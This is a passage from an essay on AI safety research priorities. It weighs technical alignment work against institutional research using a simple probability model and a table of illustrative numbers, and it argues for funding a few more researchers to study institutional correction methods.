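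Much of this disagreement is about two probabilities: *a*, the chance that a superintelligent system does what its operator wants, and *g*, the chance that the operator then uses it well. If a good outcome needs both, its chance is *a* × *g*. The table uses invented numbers to show how much a small improvement in each raises that chance.

| *a* | *g* | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from adding 0.05 to *a* | Gain from adding 0.05 to *g* |
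|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 32% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4% | 2 points | 0.5 points |

Someone who shares Casper's confidence about alignment should assign the next researcher to institutions, while someone who thinks alignment will probably fail should choose technical work. This assumes that one more researcher would improve the odds of success equally in either field, which may be wrong if one is much more crowded. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that only five to ten full-time researchers work on alignment beyond the individual AI system, including institutions, economies and cultures. The subject is less neglected than this suggests, because the estimate leaves out the many economists, lawyers and political scientists who study institutions for other reasons. But few of them seem to be asking which methods of correction would still work if AI replaced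 an institution's staff. Even a pessimist about technical alignment could support hiring ten more people to study this, since it would hardly slow the technical work and wouldn't require any company to wait.
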